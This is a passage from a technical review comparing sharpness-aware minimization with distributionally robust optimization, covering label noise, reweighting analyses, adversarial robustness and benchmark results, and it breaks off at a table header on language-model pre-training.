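The third case involves a model too simple to fit everyone. Suppose that it predicts one number $w$ for all examples, with loss $(w-y)^2$. Nine in ten training examples have the label 0, and the remaining tenth form a small group with the label 1. The training loss is

$$0.9\,w^2+0.1\,(1-w)^2=(w-0.1)^2+0.09,$$

so ERM chooses $w=0.1$. SAM's objective is $(|w-0.1|+\rho)^2+0.09$, which has its minimum at the same point for every $\rho$. DRO moves $w$ towards the small group, and the distance depends on the radius.

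| Method | $w$ | Majority loss | Small-group loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| SAM, any $\rho$ | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| KL DRO, $r=0.1$ | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

DRO over the KL ball gives the same answer as group DRO at a radius of about 0.51, where the ball first contains the distribution that weights the two groups equally.

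Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data the model will be used on. If the groups become equally common, the average loss is 0.41 for ERM and 0.25 for group DRO. If the proportions stay as they were in training, ERM is better, with 0.09 against 0.25. SAM's objective cannot make this trade, because it only includes the average loss at nearby weights. SAM might happen to help the small group in a more complicated model, but its objective gives no reason to expect that. In this example, 1-SAM moves the weight towards the majority. It strengthens every example's pull on the weight by the same amount, and the majority has more examples, so with $\rho=0.1$ the weight falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

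The conflict disappears if the model has an extra input that identifies the group. The model can then fit every group, and all four methods can reach zero training loss, as in the first case. This may be why reweighting seems to matter less as models grow, which *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) notes in earlier experiments. That paper studies weighting when the model has too few weights to fit all the data, as can happen when only a network's last layer is retrained.

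Adding a strong penalty on the weights can also bring the conflict back. In the digit experiment by Zhai and colleagues, a weak penalty left ERM, importance weighting and group DRO at the same point, while a penalty a hundred times stronger separated them and kept the training loss above zero. They prove that a very wide penalised network that fits the training data almost perfectly must stay close to unpenalised ERM. For such networks, DRO that only reweights must therefore give up some accuracy on the training set to improve the worst group by the end of training.

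### Three premises behind "orthogonal"

The claim by Kumar and colleagues that SAM and RGD are orthogonal and could work better together needs three premises:

1. The two methods perturb different variables.
2. They change training in different ways.
3. Their gains add.

The formulas for SAM and DRO differ in what the adversary changes, which is the weights in SAM and the data distribution in DRO. This difference remains even when SAM is rewritten, like DRO, as a problem over probability distributions. *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (2026), which applies SAM to networks with binary weights, does this by having the adversary choose a distribution over nearby weight settings that maximises the expected loss. The expected loss is highest when all the probability is on the single worst setting, which gives back SAM's objective.

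The second premise concerns what the penalties do to the weights during training. Their gradients, again with SAM on the left, are

$$\rho\,\frac{H\,\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}\qquad\qquad\sqrt{\frac{2r}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}\;\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,\nabla\ell).$$

SAM's term strengthens the components of the gradient along steep directions, while DRO's increases the influence of the gradients of examples with above-average losses. The two terms can still push the weights the same way. In the plain two-weight model, both point along (1, 1), and from (0, 0) ERM, SAM and reweighting all end at or very near (0.5, 0.5). In the small-group example, DRO moves away from the ERM solution and SAM does not. Either outcome is therefore possible in a real network. The formulas also leave out the separate perturbations that SAM uses in practice, which can change how much each example counts, as the next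 section explains.

The third premise looks plausible because the penalties themselves add. If an adversary can perturb the weights and the data distribution together, the objective is, to first order,

$$L(w)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},$$

and the first correction is of order $\rho\sqrt r$. But a sum of penalties does not imply a sum of improvements in test accuracy. If both penalties favour the same fit, the second contributes little, and if DRO gives extra weight to mislabelled examples, it could undo part of what SAM gains. Only experiments can decide between these possibilities, and Kumar and colleagues themselves say that their one comparison with SAM is not thorough enough to do so.

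## When perturbing weights has the effect of changing the data

SAM gives its largest gains when some training labels are wrong, although label noise plays no part in its derivation. Foret and colleagues flipped a fraction of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, kept the test labels correct and trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

| Labels flipped | SGD | Mixup | SAM | MentorMix |
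|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| 60% | 48.2 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| 80% | 26.2 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 81.0 |

Mixup trains a model on blends of two images and their labels. MentorMix was built for noisy labels, and its figures come from its own paper. With correct labels, SAM's gains on CIFAR-10 were between 0.2 and 1.3 points.

These results don't fit the view that SAM protects only against changes in the weights and DRO only against changes in the data. A mislabelled example has a high loss, so DRO gives it more weight, which is why uncapped DRO does so badly on flipped labels. SAM's formula contains no example weights, so if SAM resists wrong labels, perturbing the model must somehow change how much each example influences training.

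### How large the gain is

Kwon and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment and found a much smaller gap between SGD and SAM. With 40% of the labels flipped, their ResNet-32 reached 87.68% with SGD and 90.62% with SAM, a gain of 3 points, compared with 25 for Foret and colleagues. The two papers' SAM figures are fairly close, and most of the difference is in the SGD figures.

The results probably differ because the two groups measured test accuracy at different points in training. A network trained on partly wrong labels first learns the patterns that most labels share and memorises the wrong labels later, so its test accuracy rises, peaks and then falls. Kwon and colleagues report the highest test accuracy during training, while Foret and colleagues' low SGD figures look like accuracy at the end, after the fall. If so, most of the gap Foret and colleagues report is accuracy that SGD reached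 and then lost, and stopping early would recover much of it.

Other comparisons of peak accuracy agree with the smaller figure. In *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026) trained four architectures on CIFAR-100 with 25% or 50% of the labels flipped. SAM's best accuracy was 1.8 to 2.8 points above SGD's in all eight cases.

SAM's advantage over SGD can disappear at very high label noise. *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that SAM did worse than SGD on CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels flipped, probably because SAM has trouble converging there. Foret and colleagues had already halved $\rho$ at 80% noise to keep training stable. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports the same reversal, but it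 gives the same figure for SGD on CIFAR-10 at this noise level (28.91%) as the first paper, so the two may share baseline runs.

### A linear classifier

The peak comes long before the loss converges, so the flatness of the final minimum cannot explain a higher peak. *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) instead examines how SAM treats individual examples early in training. It begins with a linear classifier and 1-SAM, which computes a separate perturbation for each example.

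The classifier outputs $w\cdot x$, the label $t$ is 1 or −1, and the margin is $m=t\,(w\cdot x)$. The logistic loss is $\ell=\log(1+e^{-m})$. The model gives probability $\sigma(-m)$ to the class other than the label, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

1. The gradient of the example's loss is $-\sigma(-m)\,t\,x$. It points along the input, and its length grows with the loss.
2. 1-SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along this gradient, so $\epsilon=-\rho\,t\,x/\lVert x\rVert$.
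3. At the perturbed weights the margin is $t\,(w+\epsilon)\cdot x=m-\rho\lVert x\rVert$. The perturbation lowers the margin by the constant $C=\rho\lVert x\rVert$, whatever the weights are.
4. The gradient there is $-\sigma(-m+C)\,t\,x$. It has the same direction as before but is longer by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma(-m+C)}{\sigma(-m)}=\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{m-C}}.$$

This factor weights the example and increases with the margin. It is close to 1 for an example the model gets badly wrong and approaches $e^{C}$ for one it fits very well. The table compares it with RGD's multiplier for the same examples, with $C=1$ for 1-SAM and $\tau=1$ for RGD.

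| Example | Margin | Loss | 1-SAM's factor | RGD's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well fitted | 3 | 0.05 | 2.51 | 1.02 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.69 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Mislabelled | −2 | 2.13 | 1.08 | 1.65 |

The two methods rank the examples in opposite orders. In terms of the loss, 1-SAM's factor is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-e^{-C})\,e^{-\ell}},$$

which falls as $\ell$ rises. So in a linear classifier whose inputs all have the same length, 1-SAM is ordinary training with a transformed loss, just as RGD is. But 1-SAM's transformed loss curves downwards where RGD's curves upwards, so hard examples count for less. The closest relative of 1-SAM among the DRO methods is therefore the optimistic kind, such as a negative tilt, which Kumar and colleagues call min-min DRO and which people use for data with outliers.

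The reweighting can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose that ten correctly labelled examples with margin 3 and one mislabelled example with margin −2 pull the same weight in opposite directions, and that their inputs are equally large. Under SGD, each correct example pulls with strength 0.047, for a total of 0.47, and the mislabelled one pulls with strength 0.881, so the weight moves in the direction that fits the wrong label. Under 1-SAM, each correct example pulls with strength 0.119, for a total of 1.19, and the mislabelled one with 0.953, so the weight moves in the direction that fits the correct labels. The mislabelled example still pulls eight times as hard as each correct one, compared with nearly nineteen times under SGD.

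Baek and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 training points in 1,000 dimensions, where one dimension carries the true class and 40% of the labels are wrong. The peak test accuracy rose steadily as they increased $\rho$ from 0 to 0.18. In the limit of very large $\rho$, every example has equal influence on the update however well the model fits it, and each step moves the model's weights along the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. For these data, that average approaches the best possible classifier as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow. By contrast, Group DRO and CVaR give all the weight to the worst examples.

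The advantage occurs in the middle of training. Once every example has a large margin, all the factors are close to $e^{C}$, and with equal input lengths 1-SAM is SGD with a larger step size. If the lengths differ, the argument from the previous section applies, because a fixed reduction of the margin matters less as margins grow.

The same preference works against examples that are hard because they are rare. Like DRO, 1-SAM cannot distinguish these from mislabelled examples, but it gives both relatively less weight, whereas DRO gives them more.

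SAM with one perturbation for the whole batch does not reweight in this way. The shared perturbation follows the average gradient, which the high-loss examples dominate, so it lowers their margins most. Suppose a batch has two examples whose inputs are at right angles and have length 1, with margins 3 and −2, and let $\rho=1$. The perturbation lowers the first margin by 0.05 and the second by 1.00, which multiplies the examples' weights by 1.05 and 1.08, so the mislabelled example gains slightly more in relative terms. In the experiments on artificial data, Baek and colleagues had to raise $\rho$ to 100,000 before batch SAM showed any gain, and then only in the first few steps. At that setting it ended with a smaller Hessian trace than 1-SAM but a lower test accuracy, which is further evidence that the benefit does not come from flatness.

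### Splitting the gradient of a deep network

In a network with output $f(w,x)$, the chain rule splits the gradient of an example's loss into two factors:

$$-\nabla_w\ell=\sigma(-t f)\;\cdot\;t\,\nabla_w f.$$

The logit scale, as Baek and colleagues call it, measures how wrong the model is about the example. The network Jacobian lists how the output changes with each weight. In a linear classifier the Jacobian is the input itself, so perturbing the weights can only change the logit scale. In a deep network, doing so changes both.

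Baek and colleagues tested the reweighting explanation by training networks with two hybrids of 1-SAM. L-SAM computes the logit scale at the perturbed weights and the Jacobian at the original ones, so it keeps only the reweighting. J-SAM does the reverse. The table gives the best test accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong.

| Method | Best test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48 |
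| L-SAM (reweighting only) | 54.13 |
| J-SAM (Jacobian only) | 69.17 |
| 1-SAM | 69.47 |

J-SAM keeps nearly all of the 17-point gain, and L-SAM only about a tenth of it. In the ResNet18, 1-SAM does increase the logit scale of correctly labelled images more than that of mislabelled ones, as the linear analysis predicts, but this makes little difference to the accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion analysed the linear case in 2022 and attributed SAM's robustness to the reweighting in deep networks too. The J-SAM and L-SAM results are good evidence against that explanation for deep networks.

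They do not rule it out altogether. Baek and colleagues used $\rho=0.01$ for every variant, the best value for 1-SAM, and L-SAM might need a larger one. Their baseline is also weak, since they used no data augmentation or learning-rate schedule. Because 1-SAM processes each example separately, they replaced batch normalisation, which mixes information across a batch, with layer normalisation. In the more usual set-up of Luong and colleagues, a ResNet18 trained with ordinary SAM reached 93% with 25% of the labels flipped. The 17 points are therefore a poor guide to how much SAM improves a well-tuned recipe, although they make the split between the two parts easy to see.

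### What the Jacobian part does

To find out what J-SAM does, Baek and colleagues analyse a network with two linear layers, $f=v\cdot Wx$. Let $z=Wx$ be the activations between the layers. The J-SAM step for the first layer is the ordinary step plus

$$-\frac{\rho\,\sigma(-tf)}{\sqrt{\lVert z\rVert^2+\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2}}\;z\,x^\top.$$

The matrix $zx^\top$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ with respect to $W$, so the extra term shrinks the activations. A similar term shrinks the last layer's weights $v$. So J-SAM is approximately SGD with a penalty on activations and last-layer weights, and the penalty is strongest for examples with a high loss.

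It is not obvious that J-SAM should help with wrong labels, since in a single step it increases their influence. Let $W=v=x=1$, so that the output is 1, and let $\rho=0.1$. An example labelled 1 pulls $W$ upwards, and one mislabelled −1 pulls it downwards. J-SAM makes the upward pull 7% weaker and the downward pull 7% stronger.

The benefit has to come from the accumulated effect over many steps, which keeps the outputs small. If no output exceeds $B$ in absolute value, every margin lies between $-B$ and $B$, and the largest logit scale is at most $e^{B}$ times the smallest. A mislabelled example's logit scale can then be up to 148 times that of a well-fitted one with $B=5$, but at most 7.4 times with $B=2$. Well-fitted examples therefore keep some influence after the model has learned them. This is also a reweighting, though an indirect one, and Baek and colleagues offer it as a partial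 explanation. They found that training a ResNet18 with SAM considerably shrinks its activations and last-layer weights.

They then added such a penalty directly to SGD, which raised the accuracy from 52.48% to 60.8%. The penalty needs only one gradient per step and gave about half of SAM's gain, but the other half is unexplained. On correct labels, 1-SAM was 8 points better than SGD in the same set-up, while the penalty gained only about 1 point. SAM's benefit on clean data must therefore come largely from something else.

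### Shrinking some elements of the gradient

Luong and colleagues think this account is incomplete, because 1-SAM enlarges the gradients of both mislabelled and correctly labelled examples. They look at the gradient one model weight at a time.

Suppose a batch contains two images of the same true class that share a feature, and one of them is mislabelled. The model has learned the class, so the correctly labelled image has margin 2 and the mislabelled one has margin −2. Under SGD, the correctly labelled image pulls on the shared feature's weight with strength 0.119 and the mislabelled one pulls the opposite way with strength 0.881, a net pull of 0.762 towards the wrong label. Under 1-SAM with $C=1$, the pulls are 0.269 and 0.953, and the net pull is 0.684. Both pulls have grown, but the correct one has grown more, so the element of the gradient that drives memorisation is about 10% smaller.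 Luong and colleagues prove that this element shrinks whenever the model has learned the class and its margins on the two images are similar in size.

In a linear classifier, perturbing the weights has the effect of changing the data, which follows from the reweighting that Baek and colleagues derived. The disagreement is about deep networks. Luong and colleagues ran experiments with three architectures on CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped. Throughout training, SAM shrank between 35% and 45% of the gradient's elements compared with SGD. The SGD gradient restricted to those elements became increasingly similar to the gradient of the mislabelled images alone, and their cosine similarity peaked at about 0.7. That similarity is weak evidence, because the mislabelled images supply most of the gradient late in training, so the SGD gradient restricted to any large set of elements would resemble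 theirs.

They got better evidence from an intervention, in which they trained a variant of SAM that restored SGD's gradient values wherever SAM's were smaller. By the end of training, the variant had memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for SAM, while its accuracy on the correctly labelled images was similar. They also tried the reverse with their method SANER, which halves the gradient elements that SAM already shrinks. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels flipped, SANER raised the best accuracy from 61.17% to 66.34%, but it made almost no difference on clean data. The first variant also takes larger steps than SAM, because every value it restores is larger, and this could account for some of the extra memorisation.

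These results are compatible with those of Baek and colleagues, who split the gradient by the factors of the chain rule, while Luong and colleagues split it by individual weights. The elements that SAM shrinks in a deep network may shrink because of the Jacobian. If so, the proof by Luong and colleagues doesn't explain their own experiments, because it covers linear models, where only the logit scale can change. It also covers 1-SAM, whereas their algorithm computes one perturbation for the whole batch. There is good evidence that SAM slows the memorisation of wrong labels in deep networks, but the reweighting found in linear models is probably not the main reason.

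### Perturbing weights and perturbing inputs

Changing the weights can also have the same effect as changing the inputs. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, start from a single neuron that computes $w\cdot x$. Shifting the input by $\delta$ gives the same output as keeping the input fixed and multiplying each weight $w_j$ by $1+\delta_j/x_j$. For example, let $w=(2,1)$, $x=(1,4)$ and $\delta=(0.5,-1)$. The shifted input gives 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 6. Multiplying the weights by 1.5 and 0.75 gives (3, 0.75), and with the original input the output is also 3 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 6.

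Trinh and colleagues prove that, for whole networks, the training loss on corrupted inputs is at most the loss on the original inputs at suitably multiplied weights, plus a multiple of the squared size of the weights. The theorem shows that suitable multipliers exist but not how to find them, and the constant in the second term depends on the corruption. Training against perturbations chosen in some other way, at random or by an adversary, should therefore help only if robustness to the simulated corruptions carries over to real ones, which Trinh and colleagues assume. The adversarial version is ASAM, whose rescaled region is the same as a limit on the size of the multipliers.

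Of the methods that perturb data, adversarial training most closely matches perturbing the weights. It alters each training input in the most damaging way within a small distance $s$, usually to protect image classifiers from attackers who make changes too small to see. This is DRO with a transport ball in which no probability mass may move further than $s$. In a linear classifier, the worst shift of length $s$ lowers the margin by $s\lVert w\rVert$, while 1-SAM lowers it by $\rho\lVert x\rVert$. Adversarial training therefore changes the logit scale by the same formula as 1-SAM, with $s\lVert w\rVert$ in place of $C$, and adds a term that shrinks the weights. So in this model, SAM acts like the form of data DRO that moves examples rather than the form that reweights them.

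Even here, the two methods are equivalent only at fixed weights. Suppose that an example has margin 3 and both methods lower it by 1. If training doubles all the weights, the margin becomes 6, 1-SAM still lowers it by 1, and adversarial training lowers it by 2. Enlarging the weights therefore reduces the effect of 1-SAM's perturbation relative to the margin, but not that of the input perturbation.

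Outside this simple case, perturbing the weights differs from perturbing the inputs in two further ways. When the examples in a batch share a weight perturbation, it acts like a different input shift for each example, but the adversary cannot choose each shift separately. In a deep network, most of the weights also lie beyond the first layer, and perturbing them is like shifting the hidden activations in ways that may not correspond to any change in the input.

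### How far the link with adversarial training goes

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, ask how much protection against attacks SAM gives by itself. They first analyse a linear classifier with two kinds of feature. One feature is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability $p$, and a small perturbation cannot change its sign. The other $n$ features each have a small average $\eta$ in the direction of the label and a lot of noise. Together they predict the label well, but an attacker can reverse them with small changes. Zhang and colleagues measure robustness by the weight on the first feature divided by the total weight on the others:

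$$\text{ordinary training: } \frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\eta}\qquad\qquad\text{adversarial training: } \frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n(\eta-s)}.$$

They prove that SAM also gives a higher ratio than ordinary training, by a factor of about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$ when $\rho$ is small.

The factors are very unequal. With $p=0.9$, $n=100$ and $\eta=0.2$, the ratio is 0.055 for ordinary training. Adversarial training with $s=0.1$ doubles it, while SAM with $\rho=0.1$ raises it by 0.7%. Adversarial training would match SAM's increase with $s$ of only about 0.0013. The theorem confirms that SAM moves the classifier in the right direction, but implies that the effect is small.

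The effect is larger in real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The attacker could change each image by up to a total distance of 32/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
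| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, $s=16/255$ | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, $s=128/255$ | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM more than doubles SGD's accuracy under attack and also improves clean accuracy, which adversarial training does not do. The paper's headline comparison, from 3.4% to 25.4%, uses Adam as the baseline, which makes the gain look larger than it is next to SGD. Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. The fourth row weakens that advice, because adversarial training with a small radius lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points compared with SGD and gives more than twice SAM's robustness. With a ten-step attack, however, adversarial training takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

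The attacks in these tests are also mild. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file. Accuracy under attack was 37.9% with SGD, 56.4% with SAM at $\rho=0.4$ and 81.8% with adversarial training. SAM's gain also varied with the architecture, and under AutoAttack it was 11.9 points for the 18-layer network and 2.4 for a wide residual network. The paper reports 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another for the same SAM setting on CIFAR-10, so at least one figure is wrong.

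The pattern extends beyond images. Against a small language model that classifies film reviews, one word-substitution attack succeeded 22.7% of the time after ordinary training and 17.1% after SAM. For a second attack, the rates were 84.1% and 74.5%.

AWP perturbs both inputs and weights, so comparing it with adversarial training alone, which perturbs only inputs, shows how much perturbing the weights, as SAM does, adds to robustness. On CIFAR-10, AWP raised accuracy under attack from 84.8% to 86.3% when both methods limited the total change to an image, and from 79.5% to 80.1% when they limited the change to each pixel. These gains are small compared with the 12 to 20 points that SAM gains over SGD on the same dataset and the same kind of network, which suggests that the effects of the two perturbations partly overlap.

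### A distribution over weights

SAM also fits the DRO template in a more formal sense. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, let the adversary choose a probability distribution $Q$ over weight settings instead of over examples:

$$\min_w\ \max_{Q:\ \mathcal W_d(Q,\delta_w)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{w'\sim Q}\,[L(w')].$$

Here $\delta_w$ puts all the probability on the current weights $w$, and $\mathcal W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance described earlier, where $d$ measures how far apart two weight settings are.

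With ordinary distance, this problem differs from SAM's. Suppose a model has one weight, the loss is $\tfrac12w^2$, the current weight is 0 and $\rho=0.1$. SAM's highest nearby loss is 0.005. An adversary who may spread the probability can leave 99% of it in place and move 1% a distance of 10, so that the average distance is 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the adversary can make it as large as it likes by moving a smaller share further. Nguyen and colleagues recover SAM by choosing a special $d$, which equals the ordinary distance up to $\rho$ and is infinite beyond it. No probability can then leave the ball of radius $\rho$, and the problem reduces to SAM's for the same reason as for binary weights in the previous section.

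SAM is a special case of distributional robustness in which the distribution is over models. Every training example still counts equally in $L(w')$, so this gives no extra protection against a change in the mix of examples.

The framework is mainly useful for suggesting extensions, such as a version for groups of models. For a single model, Nguyen and colleagues' method takes one ascent step on half of the batch and a second on the other half, with a little random noise. On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network reached 84.14% accuracy with this method and 82.69% with SAM. The two steps have lengths $\rho$ and $2\rho$, so the perturbation can be three times as long as SAM's. The method used only one sampled perturbation at a time, and accuracy fell with more than two. The gain may therefore come more from the longer perturbation or the split batch than from the use of a distribution.

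### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian learning also works with a distribution over weights, but it averages over that distribution where SAM looks for the worst point. In a common simplified form, the method adds random Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the weights and minimises the expected training loss plus a penalty on large weights. Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, connect the two. They replace the expected loss by the tightest bound on it of a certain convex kind, and the bound turns out to contain a maximum:

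$$\max_\epsilon\Big(L(w+\epsilon)-\frac{\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This is SAM's inner problem with a penalty on long perturbations instead of a fixed radius. For every $\rho$ there is a $\sigma$ that gives the same solution, provided that SAM's perturbation has length $\rho$ at that solution and the penalty on large weights is adjusted to match. A fixed radius and a fixed tilt are related in a similar way in DRO.

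The result makes it possible to learn $\sigma$, and even a separate value for each weight. Möllenhoff and Khan's method bSAM does this and also estimates how certain the model's predictions are. On CIFAR-100 it brought a ResNet18 to 80.22% accuracy, compared with 78.74% for SAM and 76.54% for SGD. The Bayesian interpretation also fits the earlier finding that random perturbations give about half of SAM's gain, since the unrelaxed objective averages over random perturbations. Like the transport formulation, the Bayesian interpretation leaves the training data unchanged.

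### What remains of the second premise

In a linear classifier, SAM and RGD both change the length of each example's gradient, but in opposite directions. This undermines the second premise behind the word "orthogonal", that the two methods change training in different ways. For the examples in the first table of factors, 1-SAM favours the well-fitted example over the mislabelled one by 2.3 to 1, and RGD favours the mislabelled one by 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the factors leaves 1.4 to 1 in favour of the well-fitted example, so the methods partly cancel each other and are not independent.

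The premise is more plausible for deep networks. The reweighting part of 1-SAM accounted for about a tenth of its gain under label noise, and the Jacobian part mainly shrinks activations and last-layer weights, which reweighting examples cannot do directly. If that holds generally, RGD and SAM interfere much less in a deep network than in a linear classifier. The main evidence is a single ablation on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the labels wrong and a network without batch normalisation.

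## Whether SAM generalises better, and whether flatness is the reason

Part of SAM's large gain on mislabelled data comes from SGD's poor performance there. The gains are smaller on correctly labelled data, and they raise two separate questions. Does a model trained with SAM make fewer errors on new data from the same source, and if so, is lower sharpness the reason? SAM might help through some side effect of its update, and flat minima might generalise well even if SAM were a poor way of finding them.

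### The original image experiments

Foret and colleagues tested SAM on image networks that other groups had already tuned heavily. For each network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they first searched for the best learning rate and weight penalty without SAM. They then added SAM and chose $\rho$ from six values between 0.01 and 0.5, using a held-out tenth of the training images. They ran every configuration five times. SGD could train for twice as many epochs (passes over the training set), so any bias in this design favours SGD.

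The table gives the test error in per cent for four of the 15 configurations. AutoAugment is a set of automatically chosen image distortions, and ShakeDrop randomly disturbs layers of the network during training.

| Network | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, 200 epochs, basic augmentation | 3.5 | 2.7 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| Wide residual network, 1,800 epochs, AutoAugment | 2.2 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
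| PyramidNet, basic augmentation | 4.0 | 2.7 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| PyramidNet, ShakeDrop and AutoAugment | 1.6 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

SAM had the lower error in all 15 configurations on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, it reduced error by 5.1 points for the PyramidNet with few other safeguards against overfitting, but by 0.3 points for the same network with ShakeDrop and AutoAugment. SAM therefore seems to duplicate part of what the other safeguards do.

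Foret and colleagues also report that a fixed $\rho$ of 0.05 works almost as well as a tuned one. Their CIFAR evidence for this is doubtful, because the table for $\rho=0.05$ gives the same six CIFAR-100 errors for the wide residual network that the paper elsewhere reports for $\rho=0.1$. The fine-tuning results are more convincing. On a dataset of flower photographs, a pre-trained network had an error of 1.16% without SAM, 0.81% with $\rho=0.05$ and 0.63% with the best $\rho$.

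In the best-known ImageNet result, ResNet-152's error is 20.3% with SGD and 18.4% with SAM. But SAM trained for 400 epochs and SGD for 200, so SAM used four times as much computation. Foret and colleagues report enough runs to make a fairer comparison. In the next table, the budget is the number of SGD epochs that would take as much computation as the SAM run, and the SGD figure is the best SGD result within that budget.

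| Network | Budget | SGD error (%) | SAM error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 200 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 400 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 400 | 20.3 | 18.5 |

With equal computation, SAM's gain for ResNet-152 is 1.8 points instead of 1.9. For ResNet-50 with the smaller amount of computation, SAM did slightly worse than SGD trained for longer. Training with SGD beyond 200 epochs brought no improvement and made the two larger networks worse, while SAM kept improving up to 400. Much of SAM's advantage at equal computation therefore comes from continuing to improve with more passes over the same images.

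### Tests by other groups

Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared SAM on 42 image, text and graph tasks with each task's usual optimiser and with stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from the later epochs of training. SWA also tends to end in flatter regions, and it needs almost no extra computation. They took most settings from earlier work, tuned $\rho$ and the start of the averaging on validation data, and ran each task at least three times. The table shows six of the results, each in the task's own score (higher is better).

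| Task and model | Baseline | Change with SWA | Change with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 80.93 | +1.62 | +1.82 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 92.77 | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Question answering (TriviaQA), T5-based model | 67.74 | +0.40 | +0.89 |
| Textual entailment (MNLI), RoBERTa | 87.41 | +0.08 | +0.39 |
| Predicting citations, graph network GCN | 79.52 | −0.05 | +1.32 |
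| Predicting citations, graph network SAGE | 81.95 | +1.15 | −0.31 |

SAM improved all eight supervised image classifiers and was the best method on seven of the ten language tasks. On graphs it beat the baseline in only four of twelve cases, and the last two rows show that changing the architecture can reverse the result on the same data. When networks learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels, SAM's effect ranged from −0.25 to +0.14.

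Kaddour and colleagues describe the gains and losses as asymmetric, with a worst case of −0.30 and a best case of +2.60. Their tables are slightly less favourable. The 2.60 gain came from combining SAM with SWA, and the same combination lost 0.46 on one language task. SAM alone ranged from −0.33 to +2.33. The losses are still small compared with the largest gains. It is less clear that the gains justify doubling the computation, since on the wide residual network SWA achieved most of SAM's gain with almost no extra computation.

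SAM also helps image classifiers in more recent comparisons, but these seldom give SAM and SGD the same amount of computation. Chen and Zhou report that SAM raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.55% to 80.93% on CIFAR-100 and from 57.02% to 62.81% on Tiny-ImageNet. They first tuned the learning rate, the weight penalty and $\rho$ for SAM, then reused these settings for the other methods where they could, whereas Foret and colleagues tuned for SGD first. The newer gains are therefore probably somewhat overstated, though the experiment was mainly meant to compare variants of SAM.

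In *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), Tan, Zhou and colleagues found that SAM raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.97% to 77.32%. This 0.35-point gain is close to the 0.4 points that Foret and colleagues found after 100 epochs. Giving SGD the same amount of computation would probably erase the gain, since another 100 epochs of SGD added 0.6 points in Foret and colleagues' runs.

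The gains for vision transformers were much larger. SAM raised one small model from 65.03% to 69.21% and another from 71.35% to 75.42%. Tan and colleagues mention no baseline trained for twice as many epochs, but the extra training would have to add about four points to close the gap.

### Language models

Fine-tuning a language model changes its weights only slightly, and SAM gives modest gains there, as the RoBERTa results show. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) instead pre-trained GPT-style transformers from scratch to predict the next token of web text. SAM did worse than AdamW, the standard optimiser for such models, even though it used twice the computation.

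The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. The sizes leave out the embedding weights. The last two columns are for the remedies that Singh and colleagues propose.

| Weights | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
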